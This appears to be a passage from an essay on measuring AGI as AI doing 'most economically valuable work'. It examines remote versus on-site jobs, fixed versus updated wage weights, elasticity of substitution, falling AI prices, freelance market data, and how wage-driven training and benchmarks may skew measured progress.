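### Whether on-site work counts

Suppose an AI without a robot body outperformed people at every job they could do from home. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, those jobs account for 37% of all jobs and 46% of wages. However intelligent the AI was, it would fail a test that required more than half of either.

Whether the AI passes would depend on the place. Jobs that people can do from home account for 66% of wages in the San Jose area but only 37% in Las Vegas, so the AI would pass in San Jose but not in Las Vegas. It would do worse still in poor countries. Where GDP per person is less than a third of the American level, the share of such jobs may be only half as large.

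Counting only whole jobs somewhat understates what the AI can do, because it could also do the paperwork in jobs that need a person on site. *GDPval* accounts for this by including jobs it classifies as mainly digital, even registered nursing, although very few healthcare practitioners could work entirely from home.

Leaving out on-site jobs makes the test much easier to pass. If only the remaining 46% of wages counts, an AI needs to outperform people at work that earns just over 23% of all wages. This is a reasonable test of knowledge work but a strange reading of "most economically valuable work", since people could still be better at more than three-quarters of all work by value.

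Remote work is a large enough part of the economy that automating it would still matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all of it would double the size of the economy in the most conservative scenario and increase it more than tenfold in an optimistic scenario, which the essay describes as more likely.

### Laws that reserve work for people

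A law can reserve a task for humans whether or not a machine could do it. If Medicare started paying for scans that only an AI had read, that change would not make the AI better at reading them. A developer could also agree to pay for its model's mistakes, which might solve the liability problem without improving the model.

If an AI can't get credit for any work done by licensed people, the largest share of wages it can get credit for without a robot falls from about 47% to about 37%. A country could then keep AI from qualifying as AGI by licensing more occupations. The survey by Grace and colleagues avoided this problem by setting such human advantages aside. A definition based on ability should do the same, though a forecast of how many jobs AI will replace has to take the law into account.

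But responsibility sometimes requires ability as well as legal status. Wu argues that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A radiologist who signs a report is supposed to provide that check. If an AI can't detect when its own reading is unreliable, it is worse than the radiologist at part of the work, and changing the law wouldn't fix that.

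### The limit set by work that must stay human

If some knowledge work has to stay human, it limits how much AI can speed up the rest. Let f be the fraction that must stay human, and suppose AI does everything else s times as fast:

overall speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which dates from a 1967 paper about computers with several processors. However large s becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1 / f. It is at most tenfold if people still do a tenth of the work, and at most fourfold if they do a quarter. The speedup is well below this limit unless AI is extremely fast. In the first case, AI that did the rest of the work ten times as fast would make the whole job only 5.3 times as fast.

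Sceptics about precise growth forecasts pointed out in 2026 that nobody has measured f. Researchers have often measured how people spend their time, which isn't the same as how much human time the work needs. In a study published in 2016, observers followed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of the day face to face with patients and 49% on records and other desk work.

The same observations are compatible with different limits, depending on how much human work is necessary. If all the time with patients is necessary and nothing else is, the limit is 3.7 times. If half of that time would be enough, the limit is 7.4 times. If everything except the desk work has to stay human, the limit is about 2 times.

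A legal requirement may add very little to f. Signing a report takes seconds, so if the law required only a signature, AI could save most of the time a radiologist spends on the report. Medicare's rule protects more human work because it requires the physician to do the final reading.

Researchers could get a better estimate by comparing clinics with equally good results to find which uses the least human time per patient. Economists have had methods for this since the 1970s. The comparison would show the least time any clinic has managed with, though not the least possible. Trials that deliberately remove human work can test whether even less time would be enough. One trial, with 700,000 women at 30 British screening sites, is testing whether software can replace the second person who reads each mammogram (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). If it can, human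 reading time might fall by about half.

Better robots would also lower f for work that needs somebody on site. Anthropic found that robots are still cheaper than people for very few tasks, which suggests that this will happen slowly, though robot prices could fall faster than they have in the past.

The evidence on what customers want is thinner and mixed. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold the hand of a crying patient. But many people already confide in chatbots, and some say they have relationships with them. A preference for a human may also weaken when it would leave the customer worse off. A patient who says they want a human surgeon might choose a robot if its patients were much more likely to survive.

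Amdahl's law assumes that each service keeps needing the same share of human work. Across a whole economy, people can buy more of the services that need little human work, though the price of the human part may rise. If AI can't speed up the on-site jobs that account for 54% of wages, the formula limits the gain from automating everything else to about 1.9 times, close to Epoch AI's conservative scenario. Growth of more than tenfold would require cheap remote work to replace a lot of on-site work or make it far more productive.

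## Whether the weights hold once AI does the work

More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, but only about 1% of British workers do now. Machines took over most of the ploughing, threshing and milking. Farm machinery outperforms humans at most "economically valuable work" if that means the work people did before the machines arrived, but not if it means the work that is valuable today, because farming is now a small part of the economy.

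The same could happen with AI. Suppose it takes over the jobs that earn most of today's wages, and their output becomes so cheap that people spend little on it. AI would then be doing most of the valuable work if tasks were weighted by the old wages, but very little of it if they were weighted by the new spending.

A defender of OpenAI's definition could argue that tractors don't count as AGI because they are neither highly autonomous nor general, but that wouldn't settle how to weight the work of a machine that is both.

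### Fixed and updated weights

Statisticians face a similar choice when they measure inflation by tracking the cost of a basket of goods. They can keep the basket people bought in an earlier year or update it as habits change. A basket from 1990 would include camera film and leave out smartphones. An updated basket describes current spending better but is harder to compare with the past, because its contents have changed as well as its prices.

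A definition of AGI can use fixed weights, from a stated year before AI did much of the work, or updated weights, measured afterwards. Wages make poor updated weights because a job that AI takes over completely pays no wages, so its weight falls to zero and the score covers only the work that people still do. An AI could take over one occupation after another and still get a low score. Updated weights therefore have to be based on what customers spend on the work, whether people or AI do it.

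### What happens when one task gets cheaper

Whether that spending rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, in this case how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Take an economy with two tasks that each account for half of all costs. Set both prices, p₁ and p₂, to 1 at the start, and measure quantities so that they also start out equal. When the prices change, buyers adjust the quantities:

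quantity of task 1 / quantity of task 2 = (p₁ / p₂)^(−σ)

Spending is price times quantity, so multiplying both sides by p₁ / p₂ gives the ratio of spending:

spending on task 1 / spending on task 2 = (p₁ / p₂)^(1−σ)

Dividing spending on task 1 by spending on both tasks turns the ratio into a share:

task 1's share = p₁^(1−σ) / (p₁^(1−σ) + p₂^(1−σ))

Now suppose AI cuts the price of task 1, p₁, from 1 to 0.1, while p₂ stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, buyers use 3.16 times as much of task 1 as of task 2. Each unit of task 1 costs a tenth as much, so they spend 0.316 times as much on it as on task 2, and its share of spending is 0.316 / 1.316, or 24%. If σ is 2, they use 100 times as much of task 1 and spend ten times as much on it, so its share is 10 / 11, or 91%.

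| Elasticity (σ) | Use of task 1 relative to task 2 | Task 1's share of spending | Total output from the same resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 2.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 91% | 5.5 times |

The last column shows that the machine can be important even when its task has a low share of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, task 1's share of spending halves while total output more than doubles. If the machine disappeared, output would fall by 57%, although its task accounts for only 24% of spending.

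In the economy of 100 workers, the broad system outperformed people at office work and management, which made up 57.6% of wages. If it makes both ten times cheaper, and wages are the whole cost of the work, its score stays at 57.6% with fixed weights. With updated weights, the score falls to 30.0% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 93.1% at an elasticity of 2. At 0.5, the system would be an AGI when released and stop being one after customers adopted it, without getting any worse at the work.

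### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the low-elasticity case in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but its players' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown, or musicians would leave for other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

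Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and can either make one television or give ten haircuts. If we ignore the cost of materials, a television costs $200 and a haircut $20. Television factories then become ten times as productive, and wages across the economy rise to $1,000 a day. A television and a haircut now cost $100 each, although barbers are no slower than before. A household that buys one television and ten haircuts a year used to split its spending on the two equally. It now spends 9% on the television and 91% on haircuts, as in the first row of the table.

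Farming seems to have followed this pattern. US agricultural productivity has grown 3.3% a year since 1950, compared with 1.2% for private business as a whole, according to data in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Over the same period, farming's share of the economy shrank.

Computers are a more recent example. The number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold since the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti, but the share of business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. An index with updated weights would therefore count computers less now than in 2000.

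Not all work has to behave this way. Earlier research, as Bick and colleagues summarise it, suggests that tasks a technology takes over tend to lose value in the labour market, while the tasks that complement them gain it. But OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that lower costs can increase demand so much that an industry employs more people. An elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for very broad kinds of work, such as food and health care, which can't easily replace each other, but it is probably too low for two kinds of advertising.

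### A model of tasks that limit one another

Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and companies use either people or machines for each one, whichever is cheaper. Because the elasticity is below one, even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, though a shortage reduces output less than in O-ring production.

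They first applied the model to the past, using official data on output, productivity and income. No official source records what fraction of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it for each industry and period. They found that machines' productivity had grown at least five percentage points a year faster than people's.

In the model, a company switches to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. When Jones and Tonetti kept the set of automated tasks as it was in 1950 but let machines and people improve at their actual rates, essentially all productivity growth up to 2023 disappeared.

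Fixed and updated weights give nearly the same score when a machine first takes over the work. The scores diverge as the machine gets cheaper, so they could be close for the first few years of automation and far apart afterwards.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model, so that automation speeds up the discovery of better machines, which leads to more automation. In their projection, growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more, but the acceleration is slow at first. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher by 2060.

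They ran three versions. In the first, machines eventually do everything, their owners' share of income rises to 100%, and growth explodes. In the second, people keep a small set of tasks forever, labour's share rises to 100%, and growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve. In the third, the shares stay constant. Output is very similar in all three for the next 75 years.

The second version is awkward for anyone who favours updated weights. Machines would do all but a few of the tasks in the economy, but the tasks they did would account for almost none of its spending. Under a definition based on current spending, the machines would count as doing hardly any valuable work.

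### Whether the model is too slow

The obvious objection to the 4% and 19% figures is that the model's speed of automation is based on tractors, spreadsheets and industrial robots. Jones and Tonetti say 2040 is 20 years into the simulation, so it starts in about 2020, before most of the recent progress in AI. They call the paper very preliminary, say the numbers are likely to change, and name the use of ChatGPT to estimate past automation as its main weakness.

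But fast progress in AI alone doesn't refute them. Computers also improved at an astonishing rate, and growth stayed roughly steady. What matters more is how quickly AI spreads to tasks that machines couldn't do before. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI makes a fraction s of all work free, the most that output can rise is:

maximum output = 1 / (1 − s)²

If work that accounts for a tenth of all costs became free, output would rise to at most 1.2 times its current level. The limit would be 4 times for half of all costs and 100 times for nine-tenths. Work that people could do from home accounts for 46% of wages, which gives a limit of 3.4 times. Amdahl's law gave only 1.9 times because it assumes that buyers never change the proportions of the different kinds of work they buy, which means an elasticity of zero.

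The model's small results therefore largely reflect a forecast that automation will spread slowly. AI agents already do a wide range of professional tasks that no machine could do in 2020, so the forecast looks too low. The argument that the remaining human tasks limit output is more robust, because it holds however fast automation spreads, until those tasks are automated too.

### How quickly AI's price is falling

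The thirteenfold annual fall that Epoch AI found is much faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

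The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. It also varies by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach and found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year.

These figures track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, not what customers typically pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 posted prices to build something closer to an official price index. One version followed each model's own price from month to month and fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale,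 Zhu found a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%.

Both of those figures are prices per token, but the weights depend on the price of finished work. Even if each token is cheaper, a model that needs more tokens, several attempts and a human check may finish a job for about the same price as before. Zhu's data did not establish that the price of finished work fell after adjusting for quality. The data cover few of the models behind Epoch's estimate, so they can't be used to test it.

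The difference greatly affects the weights. If AI already does a task that accounts for half of spending, and the elasticity is 0.5, a 40% fall in price lowers the task's share of spending to 44% in a year, while a thirteenfold fall lowers it to 22%.

So far, AI-related spending has risen even as prices have fallen. Investment in data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. An elasticity above one would produce this rise, but the rise is weak evidence of such an elasticity, because companies invest according to the demand they expect, and the income share of computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

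### Freelance work since ChatGPT

Freelance markets are a good place to look for early changes in prices and demand, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Upwork told investors AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. The article also cites a count of more than 2.2 million projects from 2025, in which postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In early 2026, contracts for generative AI and creative production were up 90% from a year earlier, while average revenue per contract was down 13%. Together, these changes imply about 65% more revenue, so the category would gain weight in an updated index.

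*Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI and Upwork released in November 2026, reports that jobs involving AI have larger budgets and require more work. Figures in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) suggest that the extra work explains most of the extra money. Fixed-price budgets for AI jobs were about 52% higher than for other postings of the same type and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. These are associations from different sets of contracts, so they don't show that AI caused the larger budgets.

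Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied what clients look for when they hire. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026, and trained a model that used each person's profile, work history and hourly rate to predict how many contracts they would get. They then compared work that is more exposed to AI with work that is less exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release.

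In the most exposed categories, signs of skill such as education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less important to the prediction, compared with a category with no exposure. Price became about 1.1% more important. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that cheaper freelancers in those categories won 3.2% more contracts than expected from the earlier trend, and 7.9% more from mid-2025 onwards.

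The effects are modest, and Siddiq and Zhang had posted rates for March 2026 only, so they can't show how much pay changed. Their study does suggest that wage weights can shift before AI takes over a job completely. If clients no longer pay much extra for an experienced translator, translation's weight falls even while people still do the work.

None of these studies shows the elasticity, because they count what clients pay freelancers but not what those clients spend on AI instead. A client who replaces a $100 article with ten AI articles at 10 cents each gets ten times as much writing and spends 99% less. Another client may build a new service on cheap AI writing and end up spending more than before.

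The shift away from small jobs also affects benchmarks based on real projects. Upwork (2026) said in its third-quarter results that its platform was continuing to move towards more complex, higher-value work. Suppose an AI can do 16 of 100 typical projects, and clients then stop posting 12 of those 16 because they use the AI instead. The AI can do four of the 88 projects that remain, so its automation rate on a new sample of work would fall from 16% to 4.5%. The Remote Labor Index avoids this drop by keeping the same projects, but they become less typical of what clients still pay people to do.

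### Three possible repairs

One proposal is to require that AI could still do most of the valuable work after the economy adjusts. Once people had moved into the jobs AI left them and prices had settled, work done by AI would still have to account for more than half of the total value. This rules out the tractor, and it fits the intuition that an AGI should be able to do most of what people do.

However, the test is very demanding. An AI that did all remote work better than people, at almost no cost, would transform the economy but still fail the test if human physical labor stayed scarce and expensive, because most spending would go to physical work. Nobody can observe the adjusted economy until years after the system arrives. Until then, the result depends on a guess about the elasticity, and the two-task example shows how much that guess matters.

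Freezing the weights at a stated year is more practical. The figures already exist, and an AI can't lower its own score by taking over work and driving down the wages paid for it. A sensible choice would be 2022, because ChatGPT came out at the end of that year and generative AI had little effect on wages before then. However, the farming objection still applies. If machines gradually took over most of the work of 2022 by 2080, people would have other jobs by then. Calling the machines AGI because they could do the old jobs would seem as odd as calling a combine harvester AGI because it does work that farmhands used to do.

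A time limit would remove most of this difficulty. If a system had until 2035, for example, to outperform people at most of the work done in 2022, slow automation over several generations would not count. The exact date would be arbitrary, but that is a smaller problem than having weights that change because of the AI capabilities they are supposed to measure.

Publishing both the fixed and updated scores would show how much the economy had changed since the base year. Official US output statistics average an index that uses the earlier period's weights with one that uses the later period's, which makes sense because both estimate the same growth. Averaging the two AGI scores would make much less sense because they measure different things. In the economy of 100 workers, the fixed score of 57.6% measures how much of the old work the system can do, while the updated score of 30.0% measures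 how much of current spending goes to that work. A yes-or-no definition of ability should use the fixed score. The updated score is useful for deciding which jobs still need people, but it should be published with the year of its prices because it may be out of date within months.

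## How commercial incentives steer AI towards high-wage work

Pay may affect which work AI learns to do. Employers will spend more to automate a high-wage job than a low-wage one, so AI developers have a reason to train their models on high-wage work. If benchmarks draw their tasks from the same jobs, scores will rise fastest on the work that models have been trained on most, and people may mistake this for progress across the whole economy.

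### From wages to training tasks

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of Excel where it has to build a table of revenue by region. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that developers usually pay $200 to $2,000 per task. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training on each task costs about $2,400 in computing power.

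Suppose training a model for one occupation takes 10,000 tasks, each costing $600 to write and $2,400 in computing power, for a total of $30 million. A developer that can charge employers 5% of the wages they pay in that occupation would recover this cost in a year if they employ 4,000 workers at $150,000 or 15,000 at $40,000. The number of workers matters as much as their pay, so a large low-paid occupation can be worth training for. High pay matters more when AI is expensive to run, because employers may then save money by using it for a lawyer's work but not for a clerk's.

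Training tasks for well-paid jobs also cost more to write. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, while 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes copywriting work offered from $45 an hour. A task that takes five hours to write would cost $2,000 at the lawyer's rate and $225 at the copywriter's starting rate. But the developer pays for each task only once, and the savings on wages from automating the job recur every year.

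### What developers have bought

Investment banking is one of the clearest examples. El Chmouri reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (2025) that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Six months later, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that the model scored 88.5% on "internal investment-banking modeling tasks". OpenAI doesn't say whether the bankers wrote that test, but it was evidently training on banking work and reporting progress in it.

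Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training tasks, shows how large the market has become. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子's (2026) account of The Information's reporting in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the professionals, which would be about $410 million for that half-year. In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

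Developers also buy copies of websites and software for models to practise on. According to SemiAnalysis, a website copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay startups to copy Salesforce and Excel. People in many occupations with very different pay use these programs, so this spending is weaker evidence that developers prefer high-wage work than a project staffed by bankers is.

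The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be much less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. Expert tasks may still strongly influence what models learn, because they determine what much of that computing power is used for.

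Developers' stated priorities fit this pattern. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 as "a new class of intelligence for real work" and emphasised coding, computer use, office work and early scientific research. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain expected training on business software to grow rapidly because AI companies favour work that is both valuable and "quantifiable". None of these accounts gives coding's share of AI revenue, which would show more directly whether training budgets follow sales.

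### Whether checkable answers matter more than wages

AI may also be strong in some kinds of work because the results are easy to check, as the founder's word "quantifiable" suggests. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, and it can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a model on huge numbers of attempts without paying anyone to grade them. Barber and Denain report that OpenAI's o1, the model that began the current wave of this training, was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

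Mathematics is good evidence for this explanation because few employers pay for research-level mathematics. The table shows scores that OpenAI reported in April 2026. SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 test software work, while FrontierMath tests mathematics.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 43.8% | 36.9% |
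| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| GDPval | 83.0% | 84.9% | 80.3% | 67.3% |

Just over four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4. Wages can't explain such fast progress. Mathematics tasks are cheap to produce, and developers may have hoped that training on them would improve reasoning in general. Progress across many subjects did speed up after o1. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general capabilities index rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models.

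But whether answers can be checked doesn't fully determine a model's strengths either. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro but did much worse in mathematics, although a computer can check answers in both fields. This is likely because the companies chose to train on different things.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) estimated how suitable every US occupation is for reinforcement learning. An AI model rated 17,951 tasks on eight features, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether software can imitate the workplace. Tasks that need a body scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, data entry workers scored 76 and payroll clerks 75, among the highest of all occupations. The average score was 34.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of jobs, peaked at 42.7 in the third-highest-paid tenth and fell to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. After accounting for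 seniority, the researchers found no clear link between score and salary.

If suitability for training were all that mattered, developers would therefore have no particular reason to prefer lawyers' work to payroll clerks' work. The ratings are an AI's judgements of what models could learn rather than measurements of what they have learned, but two other AI models ranked the occupations in nearly the same order.

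The choice of benchmarks suggests that money matters. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to O*NET and found that the benchmarks were more likely to include tasks from occupations with large wage bills. This held when Mercor separated tasks by their exposure to AI. For example, the benchmarks heavily covered lawyers' exposed tasks but barely covered those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

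Part of this pattern may come from how Mercor selected the benchmarks. It prioritized economically valuable tasks and included its own tests, but limited the number of benchmarks from each field because software and research tests are so common. It calls the results provisional. Wang and colleagues gave convenience as the main reason benchmarks neglect well-paid management work, and found that benchmarks also largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

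Both explanations probably hold, at different stages. Mathematics and coding came first because their answers can be checked, and developers are now paying to make other work checkable partly because of the wages it commands. A legal memo has no automatic test, but a lawyer can list what a good memo must contain, and an AI grader can apply that list.

Such a list also lets a model learn from failures. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, show why this matters when a task is hard. If a model has a 5% chance of success and makes eight attempts, the probability that all eight get the same pass-or-fail result is:

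0.05⁸ + 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

The training method compares attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from them when they all score the same. If the grader gives 0.25 to an attempt that meets three of 12 requirements and 0.5 to one that meets six, training can favour the second even though both fail. A developer can buy such detailed grading for almost any office job, but it has more reason to do so for jobs that customers will pay a lot to automate.

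### When a benchmark becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, where a high score may reflect leaked test questions or narrow practice instead of general ability. Economic benchmarks tempt AI companies to target them because the scores also serve as advertising. More than a year after *GDPval* appeared, Kan and colleagues wrote that it was still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in major model announcements.

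A developer doesn't have to cheat for this to distort the results. Suppose benchmarks cover occupations that earn 30% of wages, and developers train heavily on similar work. AI's success rate rises from 50% to 85% in those occupations but only from 50% to 60% in the rest. The benchmarks show a gain of 35 points, while the wage-weighted gain for the whole economy is:

0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.5 points

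The benchmarks would then overstate progress by a factor of two, even if every score were accurate.

The size of the real distortion depends on how much training AI on one kind of work improves its performance on another. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) cites a discouraging result from the instruction-following test IFBench, where models trained on a small set of checkable instructions did poorly on new ones.

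Mehta and colleagues found better transfer when they trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. None of the tasks overlapped with the six benchmarks they used to test it. Its scores rose on all six, including from 31.0% to 43.4% on a test of adding features to software. On a test of projects much longer than anything in the training, it completed five of 20, up from one. The model seemed to have learned to finish work more carefully, for example by checking that a change hadn't broken something else, a habit that would be useful in many jobs.

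However, all six benchmarks mainly test computer work, so this is only modest evidence of transfer between occupations. In more relevant earlier research by the same group, training a model on office work, with no programming tasks, raised its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if customers believe its data improves models broadly.

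No study appears to have compared AI's progress in occupations that benchmarks cover with its progress in similar occupations that they leave out. The closest is probably *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to text-based tasks from across the US economy. Experienced workers rated the answers, and an answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

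Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups of occupations. Success rates also didn't follow pay or benchmark designers' attention. The rates were 49.8% for legal work, 55.6% for computing and mathematics, and 63.9% for office support. The computing tasks took people about 20 hours on average and the office tasks about three, so these rates don't show that AI is worse at computing. But the similar improvement is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that models improve only at the jobs they are trained on.

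The study covers models only up to the third quarter of 2025, before much of the spending on expert tasks. It also gave each model all the information it needed and asked for no more than 700 words, so it didn't test agents on long projects, where practice with particular software might matter most. A more direct test would give agents new tasks from pairs of occupations with similar work, such as lawyers and court clerks, and compare how quickly the agents improve in each occupation.

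### Who is left out

Low pay is a larger obstacle in poor countries. In the earlier example, the developer needed 15,000 workers earning $40,000 to recover its $30 million in a year. If workers earned $3,000 a year, it would need 200,000. Lower wages would also leave less money to cover the cost of running the AI, and training tasks based on American law or software might be little help there. Within the United States, some of the occupations most suitable for AI training are also badly paid, which Tomei and Klein Teeselink say weakens the business case for automating them. Workers in jobs that developers neglect may keep them for longer as a result, but their customers will also wait longer for cheaper or better services.

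Public goods differ in that a company can charge for only a small part of their benefit. An AI that spotted disease outbreaks early, for example, would, like research, benefit many people who never paid for it.

The usual reply is that profits from lucrative fields pay for general models that later serve everyone. This reply has some merit, because prices for a given level of ability fall quickly, and the results on transfer suggest that some of what a model learns from bankers and programmers will help it in other fields.

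Economic theory partly supports the reply. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which work produces data that machines can learn from. Machines eventually take over nearly all tasks if data from each task helps with at least some others and a chain of such links connects the whole economy. But a data-rich core of industries can automate much sooner than the rest, and the delay depends on how weak the links are. Companies also ignore the value their data will have for others, so when tasks depend strongly on one another, the market puts fewer resources into tasks with little data than a planner would. The model doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, and it treats data as a by-product of work, not something developers pay experts to write.

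A cheap general model may also lack the knowledge that a neglected job needs. Foody, who stands to profit from selling that knowledge, argues that an agent must know both how people do a task and how a particular organisation does it. A rural clinic may have its own forms, medicines and language, but it can't pay a company to build a copy of its workplace.

The training itself might not be very expensive, though. Training on 1,700 tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code. At the prices Barber and Denain report, that many tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million, excluding computing power. A government or charity could afford that for an occupation that AI companies ignore, and it could avoid the much larger cost of developing a model by starting from an open-weight one.
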